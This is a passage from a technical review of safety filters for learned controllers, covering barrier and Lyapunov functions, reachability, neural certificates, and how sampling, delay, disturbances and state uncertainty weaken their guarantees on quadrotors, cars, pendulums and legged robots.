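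Haroon and colleagues also replaced the override with a Lagrangian penalty on the same prediction. On the three smaller machines, the holds were 21 to 52 per cent shorter than with the filter, and the violation rate reached 35 per cent on the smaller quadrotor, even for the best saved policies. But on a larger quadrotor flying in three dimensions, the penalty matched the filter, with holds of about 0.31 seconds and no violations. The larger quadrotor used a different learning algorithm, so the algorithm may have contributed as much as the penalty to the earlier failures. The backup also failed its check on this machine, so no proof supported the filter.

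### What the Lyapunov penalty cost

Kushwaha and Biron added their penalty to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose commands and another to predict their long-term reward. The potential comes from a linear model fitted to simulated flights and cart runs. They compared four learners on six simulated tasks, training each five times. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the best evaluation reward over the five runs.

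| Task | No constraint | Penalty on mean violation | Penalty on worst quarter | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, tracking | 195.6 ± 11 | 188.7 ± 7 | 180.5 ± 14 | 45.9 ± 41 |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking | 147.3 ± 10 | 135.9 ± 14 | 125.5 ± 7 | 8.2 ± 2 |
| 2D quadrotor, hovering | 123.9 ± 16 | 115.8 ± 15 | 113.1 ± 15 | 67.4 ± 39 |
| 3D quadrotor, hovering | 165.7 ± 23 | 146.0 ± 16 | 150.8 ± 5 | 11.9 ± 12 |
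| Cart-pole, tracking | 112.9 ± 52 | 140.5 ± 1 | 115.8 ± 43 | 137.1 ± 3 |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 105.8 ± 52 | 131.7 ± 1 | 110.2 ± 44 | 130.1 ± 1 |

When the quadrotors had to follow a moving target, the penalties reduced the reward by 4 to 15 per cent. The paper's explanation is that V measures distance from a fixed equilibrium, so a moving target sometimes makes V rise even under good control. This can't be the whole reason, because the penalties also lowered the reward by 7 to 12 per cent when the quadrotors only had to hover.

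Kushwaha and Biron report that the constraint substantially reduces the variation between training runs, but the table gives this mixed support. The spread rose from 11 to 14 on 2D tracking with the worst-quarter penalty, and from 10 to 14 on 3D tracking with the mean penalty. The largest reduction is on the cart-pole, where at least one unconstrained run collapsed to a reward of 1.7. The mean and spread reported for balancing are consistent with one run at 1.7 and four near 132. Preventing such a collapse would be valuable, but five runs are too few to show how often the penalty does so.

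Reward shaping reduced the quadrotors' reward by 46 to 94 per cent, though it worked well on the cart-pole. The paper concludes that a "hard" constraint is essential, but it uses that term for its Lagrangian penalty, which doesn't block any command. The paper reports that its automatic choice of the shaping weight worked badly on the quadrotors, so a better weight might have reduced their reward less.

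The penalties did not enforce the condition to the intended tolerance of one millionth either. The paper reports long-run violations from 0.004 to 0.099. With its step size of 0.001, a steady violation of 0.008 would raise λ by only 0.8 over 100,000 full-strength updates. The worst-quarter version also has higher long-run violations than the mean version, so these figures do not show the lower worst-case violations the paper claims for it.

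Even full compliance with the constraint would have guaranteed less than Kushwaha and Biron claim. They set η to zero in every experiment, which requires only that V not rise. They say that this implies asymptotic stability, but a non-increasing V is not enough for LaSalle's argument. They acknowledge that their analysis covers the fitted model, not the real machine. For the cart-pole and the 3D quadrotor, they also scaled the model down because its predictions grew without limit, although an uncontrolled pole does fall over. A command that lowers V in the scaled model may therefore raise it on the machine.

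### When the policy needs its filter

A filter can hide a policy's mistakes from the learning algorithm. For the puck on the air table, the filter changed a thrust of (1, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.3). It would change (0.7, 0.1) to the same thrust and leave (0.4, −0.3) unchanged. All three proposed thrusts produce the same motion, so a reward that depends only on the motion does not favour the admissible one. Without the filter, the first two would speed up the puck.

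The filter also keeps the learner away from states outside the safe set, so the policy gets no training in recovering from them. If the policy later runs without the filter, a single bad command can take the machine into one of those states.

A penalty for each override encourages the learner to propose admissible commands. When Haroon and colleagues trained policies with soft actor-critic under such a penalty, the filter never intervened in their standard tests, so the machines would have moved the same way without it. A cart-pole policy trained with a different algorithm triggered the filter on only 0.04 per cent of steps, but this rose to 14 per cent when the researchers reduced the mass by 30 per cent. A policy that hardly needs its filter on the machine it trained on may therefore still rely on it when the machine changes.

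The direct way to test whether a policy depends on its filter is to train it with the filter and then switch the filter off. Haroon and colleagues' ablation appears to compare separately trained policies, so it does not answer this question. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) reports such tests in simulation, where policies sometimes came to depend on the filter. An engineer who plans to remove a filter after training therefore has to test the policy without it, including on altered versions of the machine.

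### Staying near the training data

A learned policy or model is least reliable in situations unlike its training data. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, use a Lyapunov-like function to keep a controller out of such situations. Let P(x, u) be the density of the training data at state x and command u, so that −log P is large for unfamiliar combinations. They define

G(x, u) = max{ −log P(x, u), min over u′ of G(x′, u′) }

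where x′ is the next state. G measures the least familiar combination that the machine will have to meet from now on, assuming that it chooses its later commands to stay as close to the data as possible.

A controller that accepts only commands with G(x, u) ≤ c will always have an acceptable command at the next state, because the smallest G there is no larger than G(x, u). If G and the model of the machine are exact, the controller can keep the density at or above e^(−c) indefinitely.

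Checking the density of each command separately can leave the controller with no acceptable command at the next step. Suppose command A has a density of 0.2 but leads to a state where no command has a density above 0.001, while command B has a density of 0.05 and leads to states where the controller can maintain that density. A minimum density of 0.04 for each command would allow A, even though no command in the next state would meet that minimum. The equivalent limit on G, c = 3.2, rejects A because its G is at least 6.9 and accepts B because its G is 3.0.

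The method restricts the controller to familiar situations, which may not be safe. If collisions are common in the training data, a controller can collide without exceeding the limit on G. In practice, the density and G are estimated from that data, and they are likely to be least accurate where the data are sparse.

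## Where does a valid potential come from, and how is it checked?

A filter can keep a machine safe only if every state in the safe set has an available command that satisfies the filter's condition. Somebody has to prove this for each function h. Freire and Nicotra (2024), in *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions*, call h a candidate if it is merely positive at permitted states and negative elsewhere. Candidates are easy to write down and often work well after tuning, but the filter's quadratic program may have no solution at some states. If the permitted states do not form a control invariant set, no choice of α will make the candidate valid, and the engineer has to find a smaller set inside them.

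### A braking limit breaks the headway rule

The headway rule from the cruise-control example, h = D − 1.8v, is only a candidate. Suppose the car is doing 18 m/s, 33 m behind a car doing a steady 10 m/s. Then h is 0.6, so the car is inside the safe set. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition is a ≤ (0.6 − 8)/1.8, so the car must brake at at least 4.1 m/s². But Ames and colleagues limit braking to 0.25 g, or 2.45 m/s², for comfort, so K(x) is empty and the filter has no command to send.

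A steeper α only postpones the problem. With α(h) = 6h, the car needs to brake at 2.44 m/s² at a gap of 33 m, but at 32.4 m it needs to brake at 4.4 m/s² whatever α is, as before.

The remedy is to build the barrier from an emergency manoeuvre, as before. Here the manoeuvre is braking at the limit b, and the barrier is the worst headway margin the car would reach. Let s = v − v_lead be the closing speed. After t seconds of full braking, the gap is D − st + ½bt² and the car's speed is v − bt, so the headway margin is

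h(t) = D − 1.8v − (s − 1.8b)t + ½bt²

If s is at most 1.8b, this margin never falls. Otherwise it is lowest at t = (s − 1.8b)/b. Substituting that time gives the corrected barrier

H = D − 1.8v − max(0, v − v_lead − 1.8b)²/(2b)

At 18 m/s the last term is 2.6 m, which moves the edge of the safe set from 32.4 m to 35.0 m. At 33 m, H is −2.0, so even immediate full braking would leave the car 2 m short of the required headway at some point.

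H never falls under full braking, so K(x) is never empty in the safe set. Ames and colleagues ignore drag when they derive their barriers, which is safe because drag helps the car slow down.

The formula also assumes that the lead car keeps its speed. Ames and colleagues derive barriers for a lead car that may brake, along with simpler formulas that overestimate the gap needed. When our car is travelling at 18 m/s and the lead car is currently travelling at 10 m/s, these barriers and formulas give the following minimum gaps.

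| Lead car | Full formula | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 35.0 m | 45.4 m |
| May brake to a stop at 0.25 g | 49.6 m | 78.1 m |

A barrier that is valid behind a car holding a steady speed is therefore not valid behind one that may brake. In simulations, the controller with the original headway rule exceeded the comfort limits. The controllers with corrected barriers stayed within those limits and kept the required headway, but started braking earlier.

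The same method can keep a car in its lane. Ames and colleagues require the car to stay within 0.9 m of the centre without accelerating sideways at more than 0.3 g (2.94 m/s²). If the car is y metres from the centre and drifts outward at speed w, the barrier is 0.9 − y − w²/(2 × 2.94), where the last term is the distance needed to stop the drift. A car 0.5 m from the centre may therefore drift outward at up to 1.5 m/s.

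The size of the safe set depends on the backup manoeuvre. If the cruise-control car's backup manoeuvre used only half its braking limit, the edge of the safe set would move out to 46 m. For most machines the worst value has no closed formula, so the controller has to simulate the manoeuvre while the machine runs. Ames and colleagues left open how to compute such barriers for general machines.

### Energy and quadratic functions

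Physical energy is the easiest potential to find. With the motor off, friction guarantees that the energy does not rise, as with the hanging pendulum. But energy is lowest where the machine would naturally come to rest, which may not be where the engineer wants the machine to be.

For a linear machine under linear feedback, simple algebra gives a potential centred on any chosen equilibrium. Take the mass on a rail, with its backup u = −x1 − x2, and try

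V = p1x1² + 2p2x1x2 + p3x2²

Under the backup,

dV/dt = −2p2x1² + 2(p1 − p2 − p3)x1x2 + 2(p2 − p3)x2²

Choosing a rate of decrease, such as −0.2x1² − 2x2², and matching the coefficients gives p2 = 0.1, p3 = 1.1 and p1 = 1.2, which is the V used in the Simplex example. The procedure is the same with more variables, and the equations for the coefficients are still linear. For a machine with 36 state variables, V has 666 coefficients, which a computer can find easily.

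For a nonlinear machine, the engineer linearises the equations near the target, finds V in this way, and checks how far from the target V remains valid. For example, a frictionless pendulum balanced upright obeys dω/dt = sin φ + u, where φ is its angle from the top and ω is its angular velocity. The feedback u = −2φ − ω makes the linearised equations identical to those of the mass on the rail, so the same V applies with φ and ω in place of x1 and x2. With unlimited torque, V decreases under the full nonlinear equations for angles up to about 143 degrees from upright.

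If the torque is limited to between −1 and 1, however, the feedback can only be used where |2φ + ω| ≤ 1. The largest sublevel set of V that satisfies this is V ≤ 0.252, which includes a pendulum at rest only if it is within 26 degrees of upright. A torque of 1 is enough to hold the pendulum still at any angle, so the proof, though sound, covers a small part of what the motor can do.

Freire and Nicotra recover some of the lost states by letting the sublevel set move. Their barrier depends on a reference, which is the equilibrium the backup steers toward, and the filter sets both the command and the speed of the reference. Suppose the mass on the rail is at rest at x1 = 0.98. With the reference at 0, V is 1.15, but the largest sublevel set that fits inside the position and speed limits is V ≤ 1.09. With the reference at 0.5, V is 0.28 and the largest set that fits is V ≤ 0.30, so the proof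 now covers this state.

Freire and Nicotra prove that such barriers satisfy the barrier condition for any class K function α. In simulations of two nonlinear machines, they find that barriers based on simulating a backup could perform better but took more computation.

### Sum-of-squares proofs

If the machine's equations are polynomials, a computer can sometimes prove that an inequality holds at every state at once. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² can never be negative, because it equals x² + (x − y)². Sum-of-squares programming uses semidefinite programming to search for decompositions like this.

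Clark (2021), in *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, applies the technique to machines with unlimited inputs. Wherever L_gb is not zero, a large enough command can satisfy the condition for a barrier b. So b can fail only at a state where b = 0, L_gb = 0 and L_fb < 0. By the Positivstellensatz, a theorem of algebraic geometry, no such state exists if and only if the polynomials satisfy a certain kind of identity, which the computer searches for.

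For the mass on the rail, let b = 1 − x1² − x2². Then L_fb = −2x1x2 and L_gb = −2x2, so L_fb = x1L_gb. L_fb is therefore zero wherever L_gb is zero, so b is valid.

The proof no longer applies if the motor can deliver only forces between −0.5 and 0.5, because keeping the mass in the safe set at the boundary point (0.8, 0.6) requires u ≤ −0.8. The headway rule also passes Clark's test, since the car's acceleration always affects D − 1.8v, but we have seen that it fails with limited brakes. The 2022 convex synthesis method does account for input limits.

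Finding b is harder than checking it. When b is unknown, the proof contains products of its coefficients with other unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex. Clark's heuristic starts with an arbitrary b and finds the best supporting polynomials for it. It then holds some of those polynomials fixed while it improves b, and repeats the two steps. A number ρ measures how far the proof is from complete, and neither step can raise it. If ρ reaches zero, b is valid. But ρ can stop falling while still positive, and then the engineer has no certificate and does not know whether one exists.

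The programs also grow quickly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial. To decompose a general polynomial of degree four, the computer has to find a matrix that has 6 rows if there are two variables, 66 if there are ten and 703 if there are 36. For degree six and 36 variables, the matrix has 9,139 rows.

### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does not require anyone to guess a polynomial or a backup manoeuvre. It starts from a margin g(x), which is negative at forbidden states, and computes the lowest margin V(x) that the machine will reach if its controller acts as well as possible and disturbances are as harmful as possible. (This V must stay at or above zero, like h, and need not be non-increasing.) In discrete time it satisfies

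V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

where f(x, u, d) is the next state and d is a disturbance that may depend on the command u. The computer starts with V = g at every point of a grid and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall with no disturbances. At each step it can change its speed by up to one cell per step, and then it moves. If it is five cells from the wall at speed 3, successive estimates of V are 5, 3, 2 and 2, because under full braking it moves two cells, then one, and stops two cells short. If it is only two cells away at the same speed, the estimates are 2, 0 and −1. The cart has not hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid it.

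The states where V is zero or positive form the largest possible safe set. Outside it, no controller can guarantee safety against every allowed disturbance. However, the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion, or 8 terabytes at eight bytes per point. A robot with 36 state variables would need 10⁷² points.

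### Neural candidates and counterexamples

A neural network can represent h or V without a grid. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, train three networks together: a policy, a barrier and a Lyapunov-like function that brings the machine to a goal region. They test the method on pendulums, cart-poles and drones. Their barrier B is negative inside the safe set, and the policy must satisfy

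dB/dt + B ≤ 0

Jin and colleagues define a loss based on the largest violation anywhere in a region. If this loss is zero, the barrier is valid. Because the largest violation is hard to compute for a large network, they instead minimise a loss based on averages over sampled states. They acknowledge that this may not bring the original loss to zero.

The averages can even hide a violation at a sampled state. As written, the formula averages dB/dt + B over the samples and penalises the average only if it is positive. If dB/dt + B is −1 at 99 states and +50 at one, the average is −0.49 and the penalty is zero. Counting only violations, as Kushwaha and Biron do, would avoid this.

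To prove that the condition holds between the samples, engineers can combine training with a verifier in a procedure called counterexample-guided synthesis.

1. Choose a region R of states and draw a sample from it.
2. Train h to be negative at every forbidden state in the sample. Wherever h is zero or positive, train it so that some command in U satisfies the barrier condition.
3. Have the verifier search the whole of R for a state that breaks either requirement.
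4. If it finds one, add that state and some of its neighbours to the sample, and return to step 2.
5. If it proves that no such state exists, stop. The function h is now a certificate on R, provided the machine cannot leave R while h is non-negative.

One kind of verifier divides R into boxes and calculates bounds on h and its rate of change that hold throughout each box. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the conditions hold in a box, it divides that box into smaller ones. This method also needs much more computation as the dimension grows, since halving the range of each of 36 variables just once produces about 69 billion boxes. If the verifier runs out of time, the engineer has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

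The cruise-control car shows how the loop works, with a single trainable number q instead of a network. Let

h = D − 1.8v − q(v − 10)²

and let R cover speeds from 10 to 18 m/s behind a car doing a steady 10 m/s. Full braking is the best command for raising h, and under it

dh/dt = 1.8b − s + 2qbs

where b is 2.45 m/s² and s is the closing speed. Suppose the first sample contains only speeds of 10, 12 and 14 m/s. Then q = 0 passes, because dh/dt is at least 0.4 at all three speeds. But q = 0 is the original headway rule. The verifier returns v = 18 m/s, where dh/dt is −3.6.

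With this state in the sample, q must be at least 0.091, so suppose training gives q = 0.1. Then dh/dt is about 4.41 − 0.51s, which is positive for every closing speed from 0 to 8 m/s, so the verifier can finish the proof. The minimum gap at 18 m/s is 38.8 m, compared with 35.0 m for the exact barrier. The engineer must also stop the car from exceeding 18 m/s, because the proof does not cover higher speeds. A speed limiter can do this without conflicting with the need to brake.

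### Why a low error is not enough for an optimiser

Suppose a learned barrier is wrong in 0.01 per cent of a region. A test at 10,000 randomly chosen states has a 37 per cent chance of missing the fault. If the machine also visited states at random, the fault would rarely matter.

Training steers an optimiser towards states that earn more reward. In the car example, a learner rewarded for speed would spend much of its time near 18 m/s, where the first candidate was wrong, so passing every check at 10, 12 and 14 m/s would not protect the car. If a command that the filter should have blocked earns more reward, training will make that command more likely, and the machine will return to the faulty states more often, even if the learner has no information about the fault in the barrier.

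A proof that the potential never increases anywhere in the region covers every state the optimiser might choose there, so the optimiser cannot find an exception in the modelled machine. An error rate measured on the states one policy visits may not apply to the next policy, which may visit different states.

### Barriers for machines without equations

Some machines, such as legged robots in a physics simulator, have no convenient formula for f and g. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, build a barrier for such machines from the reachability value V. They define a second function over state, command and disturbance:

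Q(x, u, d) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

The name comes from Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the value of each action at each state. The filter sends the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

where β is a class K function with β(r) ≤ r. Once V and Q are known, checking this condition takes no equations of motion.

Suppose the cart is ten cells from the wall at speed 3, so that V is 7, and β(r) = r/2. Q is 7 if the cart brakes, 4 if it keeps its speed and 0 if it speeds up. The filter requires Q to be at least β(7) = 3.5, so it allows the cart to brake or keep its speed. After speeding up, the cart could still avoid a collision, but only by braking as hard as possible until it stopped at the wall. A switching filter that checks only whether V stays non-negative would allow the cart to speed up.

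Oh and colleagues prove that, for the exact V and Q, the filter has an admissible command at every state in the largest safe set, because the command with the highest worst-case Q achieves V(x), which is at least β(V(x)). Any admissible command also keeps V non-negative at the next step, whatever the disturbance.

In practice the functions have to be learned. One network estimates Q, a second learns commands that raise it and a third learns disturbances that lower it. The third network receives each command before it outputs a disturbance. Oh and colleagues then train this network further against commands from many saved controllers, because the filter may consider commands that the final controller would never choose. During operation, the filter treats this network's output as the worst disturbance. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover these approximations.

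The first test was a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 60 degrees of upright despite pushes. Because the pendulum has only two state variables, the researchers could compute the exact safe set on a grid, and the learned set nearly matched it. They also compared the learned barrier with two hand-designed ones, running 20 simulations for each filter from near the edge of its safe set. The pushes were the worst that a numerical search could find against that filter. None of the filters failed, even though the paper classes one of the hand-designed barriers as invalid because its designers had assumed unlimited torque. Passing this test therefore does not prove that a barrier is valid.

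The second test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. An adversary pushed the robot's body with up to 50 newtons, and a trial failed if any monitored corner of the body came within 10 cm of the ground. The robot stayed safe in 100 per cent of 50 trials with the Q filter, 38 per cent with a learned switching filter and 16 per cent with no filter.

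The result is impressive for a machine far too complex to analyse on a grid, but 50 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The adversary was also the network that the Q filter uses to predict disturbances. An attacker trained specifically against the complete filter, as in the pendulum test, might have found weaknesses that this one missed.

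In a sequel, *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add the goal of reaching a target safely and then staying there. They learn one value for staying safely in the target and another for reaching a part of the target from which the robot can do so. The Go2 had to jump a 25 cm gap while an adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons. The table shows the results of 1,000 simulated attempts with each filter.

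| What the filter protects | No safety failure | Reached the far side | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Safety until the target is reached | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Safety before and after reaching the target | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The same walking policy proposed the commands in every case. It was not designed to jump, so the filter had to turn its commands into a crouch, a leap and a landing. The researchers also show the physical robot jumping successfully, but don't report how often it succeeded.

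Even with the third filter, 13.1 per cent of the simulated attempts failed. With the exact values, no attempt from a state covered by the theorem would fail. The paper notes that its guarantees do not automatically extend to learned values. It suggests conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses test data to put a probability on the error, which would give a probabilistic guarantee rather than a proof for every state.

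The theorem for the exact values guarantees that the robot can still complete the task and that, once safely in the target, it will stay there, but not that it will ever set off. If nothing pushes the robot, standing still on the near side leaves the value unchanged, so the filter would let an optimiser wait there for ever.

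## When does the guarantee fail on a real machine?

Even a valid barrier or Lyapunov function protects a machine only as far as the assumptions behind its proof hold. The theorems make four:

- The model predicts the motion exactly.
- The controller knows the state exactly.
- The controller updates its command continuously, and the command acts at once.
- An admissible command exists at every instant, and the controller finds it.

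No physical machine fully meets the first three, and the fourth often fails once engineers make allowance for the others.

### Commands held between updates

In the mass and spring system, the energy rule x2u ≤ 0 allows every command when the mass is at rest at the centre, because x2 is zero. V is also zero there, so under continuous checking the mass could never move. But if a digital controller sends u = 1 and holds it for 0.1 units of time, then x1 = 1 − cos t and x2 = sin t, so V = 1 − cos t, which rises to about 0.005 by the next update.

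As in the energy tank, the gain equals force times displacement, here u times the change in x1.

A controller can collect such gains repeatedly by pushing near the end of each swing. Suppose the mass has swung out to x1 = −1 and its velocity is still slightly negative when an update arrives, so the rule allows u = 1. The mass then turns round, and the same force now acts in its direction of motion. It moves about 0.01 before the next update, and V rises from 0.5 to 0.51. The controller then switches the motor off until the mass is about to turn again.

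If T is the time between updates and A is the amplitude, each turn can add up to about (A + 1)T²/2 of energy, with the maximum reached when the turn coincides with an update. If turns fall at random between updates and the controller pushes only when that would add energy, the average gain is a quarter of the maximum. With T = 0.1, the amplitude doubles from 1 to 2 in about 120 half-swings at the maximum gain and 480 at the average, even though every command passed the check when the controller sent it.

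The projection filter also lets energy rise while the thrust is held between updates. It corrected the puck's thrust to (0.4, −0.3), at right angles to the velocity, but as the puck turns, the held thrust begins to point partly along the motion. Over a hold of 0.1, the squared speed rises from 1 to 1.0025, so if the optimiser keeps requesting the same sideways thrust, the puck's energy doubles in 400 updates.

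### A margin for the time between updates

To stop the leak on the spring, let M be the largest acceleration possible during a hold. The displacement then differs from x2T by at most MT²/2, so the energy gain is at most

T(x2u + MT|u|/2)

This cannot be positive if x2u ≤ −MT|u|/2. Under this condition, the motor may push only against the velocity, and only when the speed is at least MT/2.

For amplitudes up to 1, M is 2, so with T = 0.1 the motor must stay off whenever the speed is below 0.1. In a swing of amplitude 1, this is about 6 per cent of the time. In a swing of amplitude below 0.1, the speed never reaches 0.1, so the motor cannot damp the last small oscillations. Recalculating the bound at each state avoids this, because small swings cannot produce an acceleration of 2 without a strong push. With M = √(2V) + |u|, the motor can brake at full force as a swing of amplitude 0.1 passes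 the centre.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, prove a similar result for barriers. At each update the command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη

where γ is between 0 and 1, and η bounds how fast dh/dt can fall during the hold. If h was h₀ at the update, then after a time τ it is at least

(1 − γτ/T)h₀ + ½ητ(T − τ)

Both terms stay non-negative until the next update, so h does too.

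The extra term can keep the machine out of a strip along the edge of the safe set. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) compares the width of this strip under different formulas for a simulated wheeled robot. With T = 0.1, an older formula gives 10⁴² units, a bound based on how far the state can move gives 0.54, and the formula above gives 0.013. Updating ten times as often narrows the 0.013 strip a hundredfold but the 0.54 strip only tenfold. When the robot had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide, it got through only with the two versions of the formula above. The less restrictive version recalculates η at every state, which took 0.018 seconds per update.

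Other methods check the future state or tolerate a small violation. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proposes predicting h at the next update and adding a margin proportional to T to cover the time between updates. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that if the error from holding commands is small enough, the machine stays in a slightly enlarged safe set.

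The same leak occurs in haptic devices, which let a user feel simulated objects through a motorised handle. The force from a simulated wall lags behind the handle by half an update on average, so the wall pushes slightly too weakly as the handle moves in and too strongly as it moves out. *Passivity Analysis of Discrete-time Counterparts of the Bilateral Controlled Teleoperation Systems* (2020) gives the passivity condition as b > KT/2 + B, where b is the handle's own damping, K and B are the wall's stiffness and damping, and T is the time between updates. A wall of 1,000 N/m updated 1,000 times a second needs 0.5 N·s/m of damping in the handle just to absorb the leak. In *Sampled data systems passivity and discrete port-Hamiltonian systems*, Stramigioli, Secchi and colleagues describe a way to couple a simulation to a physical device that preserves passivity for any T.

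### Disturbances and model errors

Suppose the actuators deliver u + d instead of u, where d is an unknown error. It could come from wind, worn brakes or a wrong value for the machine's mass. The barrier's true rate of change is then L_fh + L_gh u + L_gh d. If d never exceeds δ in size, the last term is at worst −‖L_gh‖δ, so the robust condition is

L_fh + L_gh u − ‖L_gh‖δ ≥ −α(h)

Any command that satisfies the safety condition with a margin added for uncertainty keeps the machine in the original safe set. For the cruise-control car, where h = D − 1.8v, an uncertainty of 1 m/s² lowers the acceleration limit by 1 m/s² at every state. Garg and colleagues multiply the margin by a factor that equals 1 at the edge of the safe set and may be smaller deeper inside, where an error does less harm.

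The robust condition requires a value for δ in advance. *Input-to-state safety* instead describes how the guarantee weakens as the disturbance grows. The controller enforces

L_fh + L_gh u ≥ −α(h) + ‖L_gh‖²/ε

where ε is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Completing the square shows that ‖L_gh‖δ is never more than ‖L_gh‖²/ε + εδ²/4. The true rate of change of h is therefore at least −α(h) − εδ²/4, and if α(h) = ah, then h never falls below −εδ²/(4a). The machine stays in a set that extends past the safe set by an amount that grows with the square of the disturbance. A smaller ε shrinks the extension but makes the controller more cautious all the time.

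*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the guarantee on a full-size lorry cab without a trailer. The cab drove at 16 m/s while its controller received the recorded motion of a car braking hard, as if that car were ahead. An ordinary barrier filter kept the required distance in simulation but consistently failed to on the road, because the cab's acceleration lagged behind the commands and differed from them by as much as 4 m/s².

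The researchers then set δ to 4.5 m/s² and tried nine versions of the robust filter, three runs each. In five of the nine, they let ε shrink as h fell, so that the filter became more cautious near the car in front. Five versions kept h at or above zero, and the other four let it fall 0.5 to 1.3 m below. In the five successful versions, the cab followed 4 to 25 m further back than the 25 m its designers wanted.

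The test results were better than the theory guaranteed. The guaranteed lower bounds on h ranged from −3.8 m to −253 m, while the required gap at standstill was 2 m. None of the bounds therefore rules out a collision, and the evidence that five versions were safe comes from the test runs. Making ε depend on h did improve the bound, though. Two versions behaved almost identically on the road, but the bound was −7 m with a variable ε and −203 m with a constant ε.

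### Delay

Much of the cab's error came from delay. If a delay is known, a filter can predict the state in which its command will take effect and check the condition for that state. Suppose the cruise-control car responds half a second late and is travelling at 18 m/s, 40 m behind a car doing 10 m/s. It will close another 4 m before a new command takes effect. With γ = 1 per second, using the predicted state lowers the acceleration limit from −0.2 to −2.4 m/s².

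This prediction assumes that the car holds its speed in the meantime. If the optimiser had been requesting 4 m/s² for the past half second, the car would reach 20 m/s with a gap of 35.5 m, which is outside the safe set, before any new command could take effect. The filter therefore has to treat commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect as part of the state. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) builds its barrier by simulating a backup controller that also changes its command only at updates, so the safe set accounts for commands being held constant between updates.

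Delay also breaks energy limits, because a force based on an old position can push in the direction of the current motion, adding energy. In *Passivity-based control for haptic teleoperation of a legged manipulator* (2021), an operator used a handle to move a robot's arm over a delayed link that sent forces back to the handle. Without a passivity layer, the handle and arm oscillated out of phase, the energy tank fell below zero, and the researchers froze the system to protect the hardware. Both moved smoothly when the layer was active.

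Such a layer adds damping, which makes the machine feel sluggish. The one in *Characterization of Real-time Haptic Feedback from Multimodal Neural Network-based Force Estimates* (2021) sums the energy over the last ten measurements and brakes when the total is negative, so it reacts only after some energy has escaped.

### An uncertain state

A filter that works from an estimate of the state may pass a command that is safe for the estimated state but not for the true one. Garg and colleagues require a command that is safe for every state consistent with the estimate, so K(x) becomes the intersection of the admissible sets for those states.

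For a mass on a spring with an estimated velocity of 0.05 and an error of up to 0.1, this intersection contains only u = 0, because the mass may be moving either way and no other command satisfies the energy rule in both cases. For the car at 40 m, a gap sensor with an error of up to 2 m lowers the acceleration limit to −1.3 m/s².

Garg and colleagues tested the method on a small quadrotor whose assigned path was a figure of eight that passed through a physical barrier. With an ordinary filter, the quadrotor slowed as it approached the barrier but still crashed into it. It stayed clear when the command was chosen for all the possible states. However, the theorem requires a firm bound on the estimation error, and the experiment used an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator that does not by itself guarantee such a bound.

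### When no command passes

Each of these margins reduces the set of allowed commands, and the reductions add up. The table gives the acceleration limit for the car when it is travelling at 18 m/s, 40 m behind the other car, with accelerations from −6 to 4 m/s² available and γ = 1 per second.

| Allowance | Acceleration limit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 m/s² | 58% |
| Command held for 0.1 s | −0.3 m/s² | 57% |
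| Acceleration error up to 1 m/s² | −1.2 m/s² | 48% |
| Gap error up to 2 m | −1.3 m/s² | 47% |
| Delay of 0.5 s | −2.4 m/s² | 36% |
| All four | −5.5 m/s² | 5% |

With all four allowances, no command passes once the gap is below about 39 m, although the original safe set includes gaps down to 32.4 m. Garg and colleagues warn that sampling margins can likewise require commands that the actuators cannot deliver, making a valid barrier unusable. The engineer then has to find a smaller safe set, improve the sensors and actuators, or accept a weaker guarantee.

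Two constraints can also conflict even if each is valid alone. Suppose the mass on the spring is moving right while an object approaches from behind. Avoiding the object requires u ≥ 0.2, but the energy rule requires u ≤ 0. The usual remedy is to add slack to one constraint, as in the cruise-control program, but that constraint then loses its guarantee.

Garg and colleagues use a milder kind of slack for barriers. Their program requires dh/dt ≥ −δh and lets the solver choose δ as well as the command. Inside the safe set, a larger δ allows more commands. On the edge, h is zero, so the constraint is dh/dt ≥ 0 whatever the value of δ. The program can still fail there, but the solver cannot relax the constraint to let the state cross the boundary.

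Sending the nominal command when the solver fails is risky, especially if the nominal controller is a policy trained with the filter running. *CBF-RL* (2025) compared policies trained with a filter, with a safety reward, with both and with neither. The policy trained only with the filter performed well while the filter was running but much worse without it. The policy trained with both still reached its goal without the filter. A verified backup controller is a better substitute than the nominal command, but keeping one available restricts the machine to states from which the backup can recover.

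### Does an optimiser make the errors worse?

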